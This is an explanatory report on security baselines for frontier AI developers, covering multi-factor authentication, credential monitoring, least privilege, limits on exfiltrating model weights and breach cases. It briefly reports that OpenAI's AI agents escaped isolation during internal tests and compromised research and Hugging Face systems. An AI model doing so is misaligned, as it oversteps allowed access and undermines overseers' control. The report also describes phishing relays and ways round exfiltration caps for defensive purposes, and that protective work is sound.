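# Security baseline requirements for frontier AI developers: access controls, credential monitoring and incident response

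## What a security baseline is and what it protects at an AI developer

A security baseline is the minimum set of security measures, called controls, that every organisation in a class must have. The class here is frontier AI developers, which are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Regulators have to decide whether to require three controls at these companies. The first is multi-factor authentication, which means signing in with at least two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical key. The second is continuous monitoring for compromised credentials. A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, from a password to a digital certificate. The third is automated incident response, in which software begins to contain an intrusion without waiting for a person.

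*Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee) reports that a law Illinois enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to protect their models against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. In November 2026, the Australian government announced plans for mandatory security controls and rapid incident notification. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), it has not published draft legislation or a threshold for which companies the duties would cover.

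OpenAI has also asked governments, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, to require developers to secure the systems they control. During internal cybersecurity tests, its own AI agents had escaped their isolation and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Foreign states are another concern. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels of protection. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

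### What an attacker could take

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer put in before release.

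Research insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why stealing them differs from stealing weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The gains can be large. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. Insights are also much harder to protect, because weights fill terabytes on servers, while an important insight may fit into a few sentences and exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads at once.

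Source code holds many of those insights in usable form. An intruder who reads it can also learn how the company's systems fit together, and one who can change it can sabotage the work. Thiergart thinks the incentive for sabotage will grow as AI systems take over more of AI research, because a rival could then gain more by delaying a competitor than by copying it. She warns in particular of covert tampering that slowly degrades a model and wastes months of effort before anyone notices.

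Attackers can use stolen customer data for espionage and extortion, and it sometimes includes the customers' own passwords and keys. A supplier with access to many clients is an efficient target. When the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into the identity-management company Okta in 2022, it gained access to 366 other companies, according to RAND. Attackers can also use customer accounts to imitate the model. An attacker with an employee's credentials could lift the limits on how many queries one account may send, collect answers in bulk and train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

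Computing capacity is worth stealing for its own sake, since an intruder can run any workload at the developer's expense. It is worth more to someone who already holds stolen model weights, because all they still need to run the model is chips and the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

Internal agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code or running experiments. To do this, they hold machine credentials, the credentials software uses, such as API keys. An outsider who hijacks an agent gains access to everything the agent can reach. An agent may also cause a breach without an outsider, as happened at OpenAI, so Thiergart wants companies to treat AI systems as a new type of insider threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that even without an attack, a coding assistant with broad access to the codebase can show restricted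 material to employees who do not have permission to see it.

### The attackers and the five security levels

RAND's 2024 report is still the common reference for who might attack an AI developer. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. The budget given for each class covers a single operation.

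| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can likely stop | Size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
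| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but for SL5, the highest level, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the same.

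The report also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at model weights, in nine groups. They range from unpatched software to bribery and, at the extreme, military takeover of the building. The most important group for this kind of baseline is the compromise of existing credentials, which covers four vectors. In social engineering, an attacker tricks an employee into handing over a credential or approving a sign-in. In password guessing, software tries common and leaked passwords. Exploitation of exposed credentials takes advantage of carelessness, such as a key that a programmer left in public code. In expansion of access, an intruder uses one foothold to collect more credentials.

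Stolen credentials matter more than their share of four vectors out of 38 may suggest, because a stolen credential costs little and can be the whole attack or the first step in a longer one. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts about the theft of insights, the experts rated social engineering and exposed credentials as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, the amateur with $1,000. These attacks succeed mainly through human and procedural failures on the defender's side, which minimum rules can correct. Both RAND studies rest on expert judgement rather than measured break-in rates, though experts in the 2024 study disagreed least about ordinary digital attacks and about the less capable attackers.

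### How a baseline differs from a target, a certificate and a promise

A company can implement every measure in a security baseline and still fall short of its target level, which is defined by the result it wants to achieve. A developer that aims for SL3, for example, wants to stop a crime syndicate, and may need measures that are not on any list. RAND's levels come with benchmark lists of measures that resemble a baseline, but the researchers say the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

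Certification adds an outside party that checks the measures and vouches for them. A later RAND study of compliance in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that a functioning regime needs leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification and enforcement. Of these, a baseline supplies only the security requirements.

A voluntary commitment may contain the same measures as a baseline, but the company chooses them and can drop them. A rule that everyone with access to model weights must sign in with a hardware key, for example, can bind a developer much more or less strongly depending on where the obligation comes from.

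A rule set by statute covers every company within the law's scope, and only the legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority, can relax it. The Illinois act is an example, although its duty to safeguard weights is a general one. If the rule is a contract condition, a customer such as a government agency can refuse to buy, or cancel, when the developer breaks it. That can put strong pressure on developers, but only on those that want the contract, and it often applies only to the systems that serve it.

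A published promise binds a company through its reputation and any liability for false statements. In the safety frameworks they released in 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to tie the strength of their precautions to the capability of their models. RAND said in 2024 that such frameworks did not yet include concrete plans for security. An internal policy binds only employees, and outsiders may never learn that it exists or that an executive has granted an exception. This is reasonable for most companies, since they bear most of the harm from their own mistakes. RAND objects that a frontier developer's mistakes could harm people far outside the company, so one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat can put everyone at risk.

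### A stolen login, from theft to containment

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer sometimes checks her work account from a home computer infected with an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens. The attacker now has her password and her session token, the data her browser keeps after sign-in so that she doesn't have to sign in again. RAND describes a very similar real case, in which intruders breached the password-manager company LastPass through outdated software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the password to reach sensitive company material.

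Authentication checks that a user is who they claim to be. If the researcher's account needs only a password, the attacker can log in with the stolen password. A second factor stops someone who has only the password. A stolen token is harder to defend against because it shows that the researcher has already passed the check. RAND's SL2 benchmark limits the damage by requiring a hardware key for every sensitive action, or again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. The attacker might still read the researcher's email but could not open the weight store without her hardware key.

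Authorisation determines what an account may do once its user has signed in. An attacker who signs in as a researcher has all of her access, so if she can read the whole codebase and copy any model, the attacker can too. The principle of least privilege limits what the attacker can take by giving each person or program only the access its task needs. RAND's SL1 benchmark applies this principle through a few broad roles, such as engineering and human resources. At SL2 the security team frequently removes permissions that people no longer need, and at SL3 sensitive access can require approval from more than one person.

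Detection means noticing that something is wrong. Even at SL1, a log records which account opened the weights and when, but someone has to read the log to spot a problem. SL3 adds software that continuously looks for anomalies. In the researcher's case, it might flag a sign-in from an unknown device followed by the download of a project she has never worked on. Credential monitoring could have alerted the developer even earlier if her password had turned up in a batch of stolen logins before anyone used it.

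After an alert, the developer responds by ending the session, locking the account and disconnecting any infected machine. At SL2, a qualified team is on call around the clock. Automating the first steps helps when an attacker needs only ten minutes and the engineer on call is asleep. Locking one account may not be enough, because an attacker who has used the session to create a new API key, or who found an old one in the code, can still get in after the researcher changes her password. The developer has contained the theft only when it has replaced every credential that the account could have exposed.

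RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for developers to report confirmed or suspected severe breaches to law enforcement and other stakeholders. These reports can warn customers whose data the compromised account could access, and other developers the same attacker may target next. They cannot recover leaked weights. By 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

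### Which levels a baseline can serve

A legal minimum built from multi-factor authentication, credential monitoring and automatic response can support RAND's security levels 1 and 2 (SL1 and SL2). The SL1 benchmark includes ordinary multi-factor authentication, least privilege and basic incident response. SL2 adds hardware keys for sensitive access, logs that nobody can edit and a funded response team. RAND's experts largely agreed on these two lists, which makes them easier to turn into a rule. Most companies already had some form of multi-factor authentication in 2024, so a requirement would probably help mainly by closing gaps, such as a forgotten contractor account or an old server that still accepts a password. RAND likewise considers blind spots the chief concern at SL2. The three measures alone would not meet SL2, which also includes encrypted weights, prompt software updates and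 penetration tests by outsiders.

The baseline is necessary at SL3 but clearly insufficient. Multi-factor authentication will not flag a dishonest researcher who signs in with her own key, from her own laptop, during working hours. RAND therefore calls for an insider-threat programme, fewer people with access to the weights, and software that makes copying difficult as the only way for those people to work with them. It also calls for two independent layers of security, in case one fails.

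A security baseline alone cannot meet RAND's SL4 or SL5. An intelligence service that knows of dozens of unpublished software flaws may not need a researcher's login to get in. At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software alone at critical points and calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, it calls for storing the weights on a completely isolated network, and in 2024 it judged that level unattainable for the time being. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities with links that carry data in only one direction.

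States use stolen logins when those are good enough. RAND recounts that a group based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to enter the US Office of Personnel Management's systems and reach tens of millions of personnel records. A baseline would remove that easy route and push such a group towards slower or riskier methods. Some of those methods are not very slow for obtaining research insights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence as the top threat, and an employee who talks too freely at a conference can reveal a research technique without anyone logging in.

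## Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) combines at least two of three kinds of proof: something the user knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone or a hardware key; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Two proofs of the same kind, such as a password and a security question, count as one factor because a thief who can trick someone into giving up the password can usually get the answer the same way.

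The usual benchmark is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its fourth revision, published in July 2025, defines three authentication assurance levels (AALs).

| Level | What the user must prove | Protection against fake sites | Longest session before a new sign-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL1 | One factor; a password alone will do | None required | 30 days (recommended) |
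| AAL2 | Two different factors | The service must offer a phishing-resistant option, but users may pick another | 24 hours (recommended) |
| AAL3 | Two different factors, including a cryptographic key that cannot leave its hardware | Required | 12 hours (mandatory) |

NIST accepts a fingerprint only together with a physical device, at every assurance level, so a hardware key that unlocks with a fingerprint supplies both factors in one touch.

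The difference between AAL2 and AAL3 matters most for a security baseline. A company can meet AAL2 even if every employee signs in with a password and a six-digit code from a phone app, as long as the system also offers a phishing-resistant option. NIST requires federal agency staff to use phishing-resistant sign-in, but a private developer that adopts AAL2 can leave it optional.

### Two sign-ins on the same fake site

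Suppose an attacker wants access to the account of a researcher at a frontier developer. The attacker registers a web address that resembles the address of the company's sign-in page and emails her a link to it. Software at the fake address relays what she types to the real page and shows her the real page's responses.

If she uses a one-time code, the attack runs like this:

1. She opens the link and types her username and password. The attacker's software enters both on the genuine page.
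2. The genuine page accepts the password and asks for the code from her phone. The fake page shows her the same request.
3. She reads the code from her app and types it in. The software passes it on before it expires.
4. The genuine site finds the code correct and opens a session. It sends the session token to the computer that signed in, which belongs to the attacker.
5. The fake page shows her an error message or forwards her to the real site, and she may never notice.

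A one-time code can be correct and current, but it doesn't show where the user typed it. For this reason, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* does not class any hand-typed code as phishing-resistant. A short lifetime doesn't help much. NIST calls for time-based codes to change at least every two minutes, but relay software needs only seconds to pass one on.

Prompts that ask the user to tap "Yes" on her phone have the same weakness, since she is expecting a prompt at that moment. They are also open to bombardment, in which an attacker who already has the password keeps sending prompts until she approves one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts approval by a simple tap and now requires the user to transfer a code from one device to the other. This addresses bombardment but not the relay, because the fake page can show her the code.

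FIDO2 is a set of specifications for security keys, and WebAuthn is the standard through which websites and browsers use them. When the researcher registers her key with the company's site, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for that site alone. It keeps the private number inside the hardware to make signatures and gives the site the public number, which can only check them. At each sign-in, the site sends a random number called a challenge, which the browser passes to the key along with the address of the site it is connected to. When the researcher touches the key, it signs both.

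On the fake site, the attacker's software fetches a real challenge from the genuine page and forwards it to the researcher's browser. But the browser reports the fake site's address, and her key holds no private number for that address, so it cannot sign the challenge. Even if the attacker obtained a signature, it would cover the wrong address, and the genuine site would reject it. The sign-in therefore fails even if the researcher is completely fooled. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires this kind of protection, "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

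Consumer products call WebAuthn credentials passkeys, and many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account. A synced passkey resists fake sites as well as a hardware key does, but its private key can be copied, so someone who takes over the cloud account may be able to take the passkey too. NIST allows synced passkeys at AAL2 but not at AAL3. Fallback login methods can also let an attacker get around WebAuthn. If the genuine page has a "use a code instead" link, the attacker can follow it and ask the researcher for a code.

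A rule that only requires "MFA" is not specific enough. It needs to require phishing-resistant authentication and forbid weaker methods on the same account. For accounts that can reach model weights, it should also require keys that cannot leave their hardware. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, already recommends phishing-resistant MFA and suggests security keys for the more privileged parts of the network. These are only recommendations, though, and the Forum adds that they may not apply to every firm in every situation.

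### How much MFA helps

Microsoft tells its customers that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks, most recently in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) give a detailed estimate of that size in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* They all worked at Microsoft, which sells the service they studied.

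Meyer and colleagues studied business accounts that Microsoft had reviewed for suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists read the logs to decide whether an intruder had got in, and confirmed 1,525 compromises among accounts with MFA and 15,195 among accounts without it. Meyer and colleagues then used random samples to estimate what share of all accounts the reviewed group represented, roughly 2.6% of those with MFA and 0.2% of those without, and divided the confirmed cases by that share. This gave about 59,000 compromised accounts with MFA and 7.1 million without, or 0.0079% and 1.0071% of each group. The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.2%.

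The study compares organisations that chose MFA with organisations that didn't. Those that chose it probably have other good security practices too, and the study cannot separate the effect of those practices from the effect of MFA. It also averages over all accounts, most of which no determined attacker had specifically targeted.

A second sample in the study is closer to an AI developer's situation. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had demonstrably tried the stolen password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text message codes failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1%. Meyer and colleagues give no separate figure for hardware keys.

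A failure rate of 1.44% is small for one person, but the risk adds up across a company. If an attacker holds the passwords of 50 employees and each account has an independent 1.44% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9856^50, or about 52%. Independence is a crude assumption. Most attacks in the sample were also not aimed at high-value companies, so I would expect a serious attacker to succeed more often.

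*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko et al., 2019) found that attackers who choose specific victims get past the weaker methods more often than other attackers do. The researchers, from Google and New York University, analyzed more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts, mainly from the spring of 2018. Google had asked for extra proof of identity at these suspicious sign-ins, and the researchers counted how often the attackers failed to provide it.

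| Extra proof | Automated bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code by text message | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Prompt on the phone | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Code from an app | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Both of two cases |

Prompts probably work better than text messages because they show the device and location behind the sign-in, which gives the victim a chance to notice something wrong. Text messages failed to stop targeted attacks about one time in four. Thomas and Moscicki (2019) report in *New research*, Google's summary of the work, that hiring a group to carry out such an attack on one account costs around $750, which is less than the $1,000 budget of the weakest attacker on RAND's scale.

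The seemingly perfect results for security keys are based on very few cases, so the margins of error are wide. Thomas and Moscicki also report that nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. How the keys work is a better reason to trust them than these results, because a relay attack has no valid signature to pass on.

Keys and phones do make signing in harder. In one Google experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when the system asked for it. Among people who already used two-factor sign-in, Doerfler and colleagues found that only 67% of security-key challenges succeeded. Most of the others failed because people skipped the step or gave up, and almost nobody who tried the key failed. An employer can reduce that problem by giving everyone a spare key.

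In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025) classified the identity attacks it saw from April to June 2025. More than 97% were attempts to guess passwords, and only 0.24% used relaying sites. MFA does very well in statistics like these because most of the attacks they count are simple password guessing. A state or crime syndicate that wants one particular company's research has good reason to use the rarer methods.

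### Phishing in the AI field

Attackers are already impersonating AI insiders to target policy experts. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes findings that the security firm Proofpoint released on 1 October 2026. In February, a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, asking for feedback on military use of Anthropic's model Claude. From July, the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, an economist who used to work at the State Department, and invited experts to join an invented AI policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to get the recipients' passwords.

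Proofpoint links the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied US hacking allegations. The campaign had fewer than ten targets, and Proofpoint thinks the group wanted to learn how the US makes policy rather than to steal technology. The campaign is therefore not evidence of an attack on a developer's own staff, but it does show that someone will spend months on believable approaches to a few people in this field. A researcher at a developer would find an email that appeared to come from a known colleague at Anthropic just as plausible. A security key would protect her password-protected accounts from a fake sign-in page, but it would not protect her laptop from an infected file.

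### One account without MFA

Two breaches that came to light in 2024 show that MFA can do little good if some accounts lack it. In one, a Russian state group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard began trying likely passwords on a small number of the company's accounts in late November 2023. One password worked on an old test account that had no MFA. The group used that account to take over an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate systems, then used the application to give itself access to employees' mailboxes. It read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff until Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. In March, Microsoft said the group had used information from those emails to get into some of its source code.

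The account predated Microsoft's policy requiring MFA. Microsoft wrote at the time that its current policies would have required MFA if a team had set up the same account that year.

Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the US health system, had a similar gap. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth Group, told Congress in May 2024 that criminals had used stolen credentials on 12 February to enter a remote-access portal that lacked MFA. They moved through the network, copied data and, nine days after entering, released ransomware. The company paid a $22 million ransom, and the breach affected roughly 190 million people. UnitedHealth's policy already required MFA on internet-facing systems, but the group had bought Change Healthcare in 2022 and was still updating that company's older systems.

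An adoption figure would have hidden both gaps. A company with 10,000 accounts and MFA on 99.9% of them still has ten that require only a password, and an attacker who tries passwords across many accounts is in effect searching for those ten. The important question is whether any entry point still accepts a password alone. To answer it, a developer needs a full list of its accounts and entry points, including test systems, contractors' accounts and anything inherited through acquisitions. It also needs a central setting that refuses password-only sign-ins, because forgotten systems will be missed if each team has to switch MFA on itself.

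Both intruders got in by a route that a second factor would have blocked or at least made much harder. MFA still might not have prevented either breach, because Midnight Blizzard was patient enough to look for another way in, and at Microsoft the forgotten application with excessive permissions contributed as much to the damage as the weak account.

### What gets past MFA

Even when every account uses multi-factor authentication, it protects only the sign-in. A session token stolen afterwards works whether the researcher signed in with a text message or a hardware key. In Microsoft's figures for spring 2025, token theft by malware made up 2.4% of identity attacks, about ten times the share of attacks through relaying sites. Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token works. At AAL3, NIST requires sessions to end after 12 hours, which is still enough time to copy source code, and recommends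 ending them after 15 minutes without activity.

Other attacks use the genuine sign-in page. In consent phishing, the attacker builds an application with a harmless name and asks the victim to connect it to her work account. She signs in at the real site with her security key and clicks "accept", and the application can then read her files. Microsoft warns that resetting her password doesn't remove this access. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a sign-in on their own machine and persuades the victim to enter the resulting code on the genuine page. Her key doesn't block either attack, because the address is correct. Developers therefore have to limit which applications staff may connect and which sign-in methods the system accepts.

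Attackers can also use account recovery to bypass multi-factor authentication. Companies need a way to restore access for people who lose their security keys, so an attacker can call the help desk and claim to be a researcher who has lost hers. If the help desk accepts a date of birth and a staff number, the account is only as secure as those two facts. An attacker who gets in briefly through a weaker method may also register a key of their own and keep access. NIST treats even a change of phone number as adding a new authenticator, which requires the same checks. For staff with access to model weights, a developer could require the existing key or an in-person check before anyone adds a new key.

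MFA that requires touching a hardware key does not cover machine credentials, because software cannot touch the key. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* identifies service accounts and other non-human identities as a particular gap in MFA coverage. Microsoft sees attackers moving towards these identities as staff accounts get harder to break into. The gap is likely to be wide at an AI developer, where many agents have their own credentials.

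MFA also does not stop a dishonest insider, who can lend a key to someone else. NIST states that its assurance levels protect against credential theft and are not meant to prevent deliberate sharing.

### Staff and customers

Everything so far concerns the people who work for a developer. Attackers can also take over a customer's account, which gives them the customer's data and lets them use the developer's models in whatever ways the customer is allowed to. That access has become more valuable now that developers reserve some capabilities for users they have vetted.

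OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security researchers and organisations access to advanced models for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking vulnerabilities. According to *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026), individual members had until 1 September 2026 to turn on Advanced Account Security with a hardware-backed passkey, or they would return to ordinary users' access. The programme also lets members switch off weaker sign-in methods, and OpenAI arranged a discount on a pack of two keys, which gives each buyer a spare.

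The reasoning is that vetting a researcher achieves little if a criminal can then phish the account. However, the rule covers individual members, and Mitchell does not report an equivalent deadline for the organisations in the programme. The rule also does not protect the model weights, whose security depends on how OpenAI's own employees sign in. Mitchell reports that OpenAI already uses hardware keys internally.

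A legal requirement would need to treat employees and customers separately. A developer can give every employee two hardware keys and require their use, but it cannot easily do the same for hundreds of millions of chatbot users, many of whom would lock themselves out. For most customers, the AAL2 approach of offering a phishing-resistant option seems proportionate, with a hardware key required only for accounts that unlock capabilities the developer withholds from the public.

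## Limits on what signed-in staff and software agents can reach

MFA verifies a user's identity, and authorisation determines what that user may access. A developer can do one well and the other badly.

### One request to copy model weights

Suppose a researcher wants to copy the weights of an unreleased model from the company's storage to her team's test machines. She has signed in with a hardware key, which confirms her identity. If the company checks nothing else, she can copy the weights.

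Under role-based access, the company attaches permissions to job roles and assigns people to them. A researcher's role might let her run a model but not copy its weights, so the system would refuse a copy request from her or from a thief using her session. RAND includes such limits in its list of recommended controls for model weights. But if 300 people share a role and three of them sometimes need to copy weights, the company has to create a separate role for those three or give the other 297 a permission they don't need.

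Least privilege means giving each person only the access their task requires. A researcher who asks for a copy of a model's weights to see how it answers a set of test questions only needs to send it the questions and read the replies. The company can refuse the copy and give her a query interface instead, and it could probably handle many requests for weights this way. Keeping access limited over time is harder, because people rarely complain about having too much and old permissions accumulate until someone removes them.

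Sometimes a researcher needs the weights file itself, for instance because her experiment changes the weights. Temporary elevation of rights lets her request access by naming the model, the destination and the reason, and then gives her the right to copy that one model for, say, four hours. Outside those hours, a thief who took over her session would not have that right. This protection depends on a person or system examining each request, because if every request were granted automatically, the thief could request the right too.

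Network segmentation divides the company's network into zones and allows traffic between them only at controlled points. In this example, the weight store accepts connections only from the test machines. The researcher can start an approved copy from the store to the test machines, but she cannot copy the file to her laptop, and malware on the laptop cannot reach the store directly. RAND's list also calls for keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. The weak spots are the controlled points and the administrators who can change their settings.

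Two-party authorisation requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. If a researcher wants to copy a model, for example, a colleague sees which model it is, where it will go and why, and the copying starts only if he agrees. A thief must therefore also deceive the colleague, and a dishonest researcher must persuade him to take part. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed this rule for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have standing access to critical production systems, and anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business reason. Anthropic said at the time that it was implementing the rule and that even young AI companies could do so. The rule gives little protection if one administrator can switch it off alone, or if the colleague approves every request.

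### Slowing the way out

Someone may still get past all of these rules, so a developer can also limit how fast data leaves the zone that holds the weights. Take a file of 1 terabyte (10^12 bytes) and an exit capped at 1 megabyte (10^6 bytes) per second:

10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 seconds, and 10^6 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 11.6 days.

Over an uncapped link of 10 gigabits per second, the same file could be copied out in about 13 minutes. Researchers can still work under such a cap because the people who use a model need its answers, and text takes little bandwidth. One megabyte per second is roughly 160,000 words per second, which is enough for an internal test cluster but not for a public service with millions of users.

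The cap has to apply to the total data leaving the zone. If it applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls ten machines can send a tenth of the file through each and finish in 28 hours. A thief can also shrink the file first by storing each number less precisely, and halving the file's size halves the transfer time. The full 11.6 days help only if someone notices the transfer while it is running. The developer sometimes has to move weights quickly, for example to a new data centre, and needs an exception to its own cap. A thief would want to use that exception too, so it is a natural place to require two-party authorisation.

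### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty.

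Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). They also say he used an internal productivity tool to ask where the company's leaders met. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex and reports repeated queries about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Reuters describes a court filing that says he also used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that surveillance footage from 5 October allegedly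 shows him checking behind the television, and that security staff found a second, similar device in his bag that day.

In November, prosecutors said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The OpenAI recordings date from throughout September, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Investigators think someone installed the recorder that was found around 28 September, so it cannot have made most of them. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that his phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder.

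Nobody disputes that a recorder was in the room or that Alfozan worked for OpenAI, but it has not been proven that he put it there. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, and the defence wants to postpone it. His purpose is even less clear. Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that in October the government called him a danger to national security because of the allegations and his Saudi connections. Ortutay and Marcelo (2026) noted in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* that prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

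By late November, prosecutors had told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" in the case at that point. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Possession alone doesn't prove theft, and the indictment covers only the interception of conversations. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, but this is the company's own finding and predates the later filings.

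If the allegations are true, MFA would not have helped, because Alfozan was an employee who could sign in as himself, with a hardware key if the company required one, and the recorder needed no sign-in. Some other limits could have made the alleged steps harder.

| Alleged step | Limit that could have helped | What would still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using an internal AI tool to find executives' meetings and travel | Open such documents only to people who plan or attend the trips, and bind the tool to the same permissions | Word of mouth |
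| Entering the executive conference room | A door that opens only for people on the booking list, and a camera inside | A device planted by someone with a valid booking |
| Recording meetings | Frequent physical searches and scans for unknown radio signals | A recorder that only stores sound, until the next search |
| Photographing a confidential document | No personal phones where staff handle such documents | Notes and memory |
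| Uploading recordings from a personal computer | None on the company's network, since the upload need not pass through it | The whole upload |

A rule about who may book a room does not physically keep other people out, and this room had no camera in late September. Disabling data transfer on the television's USB port would not have helped either. Prosecutors say Alfozan had modified the recorder so that no data could pass between it and the television, so the port could only have supplied power. OpenAI found this device within about two days, but if the earlier recordings are genuine, other devices had gone unnoticed for weeks.

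Physical zones are the office equivalent of network segmentation. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

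### A code repository that many people can read

The alleged searches also raise the question of how much an ordinary employee should be able to read. In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The story, which AsiaOne ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relies on five unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

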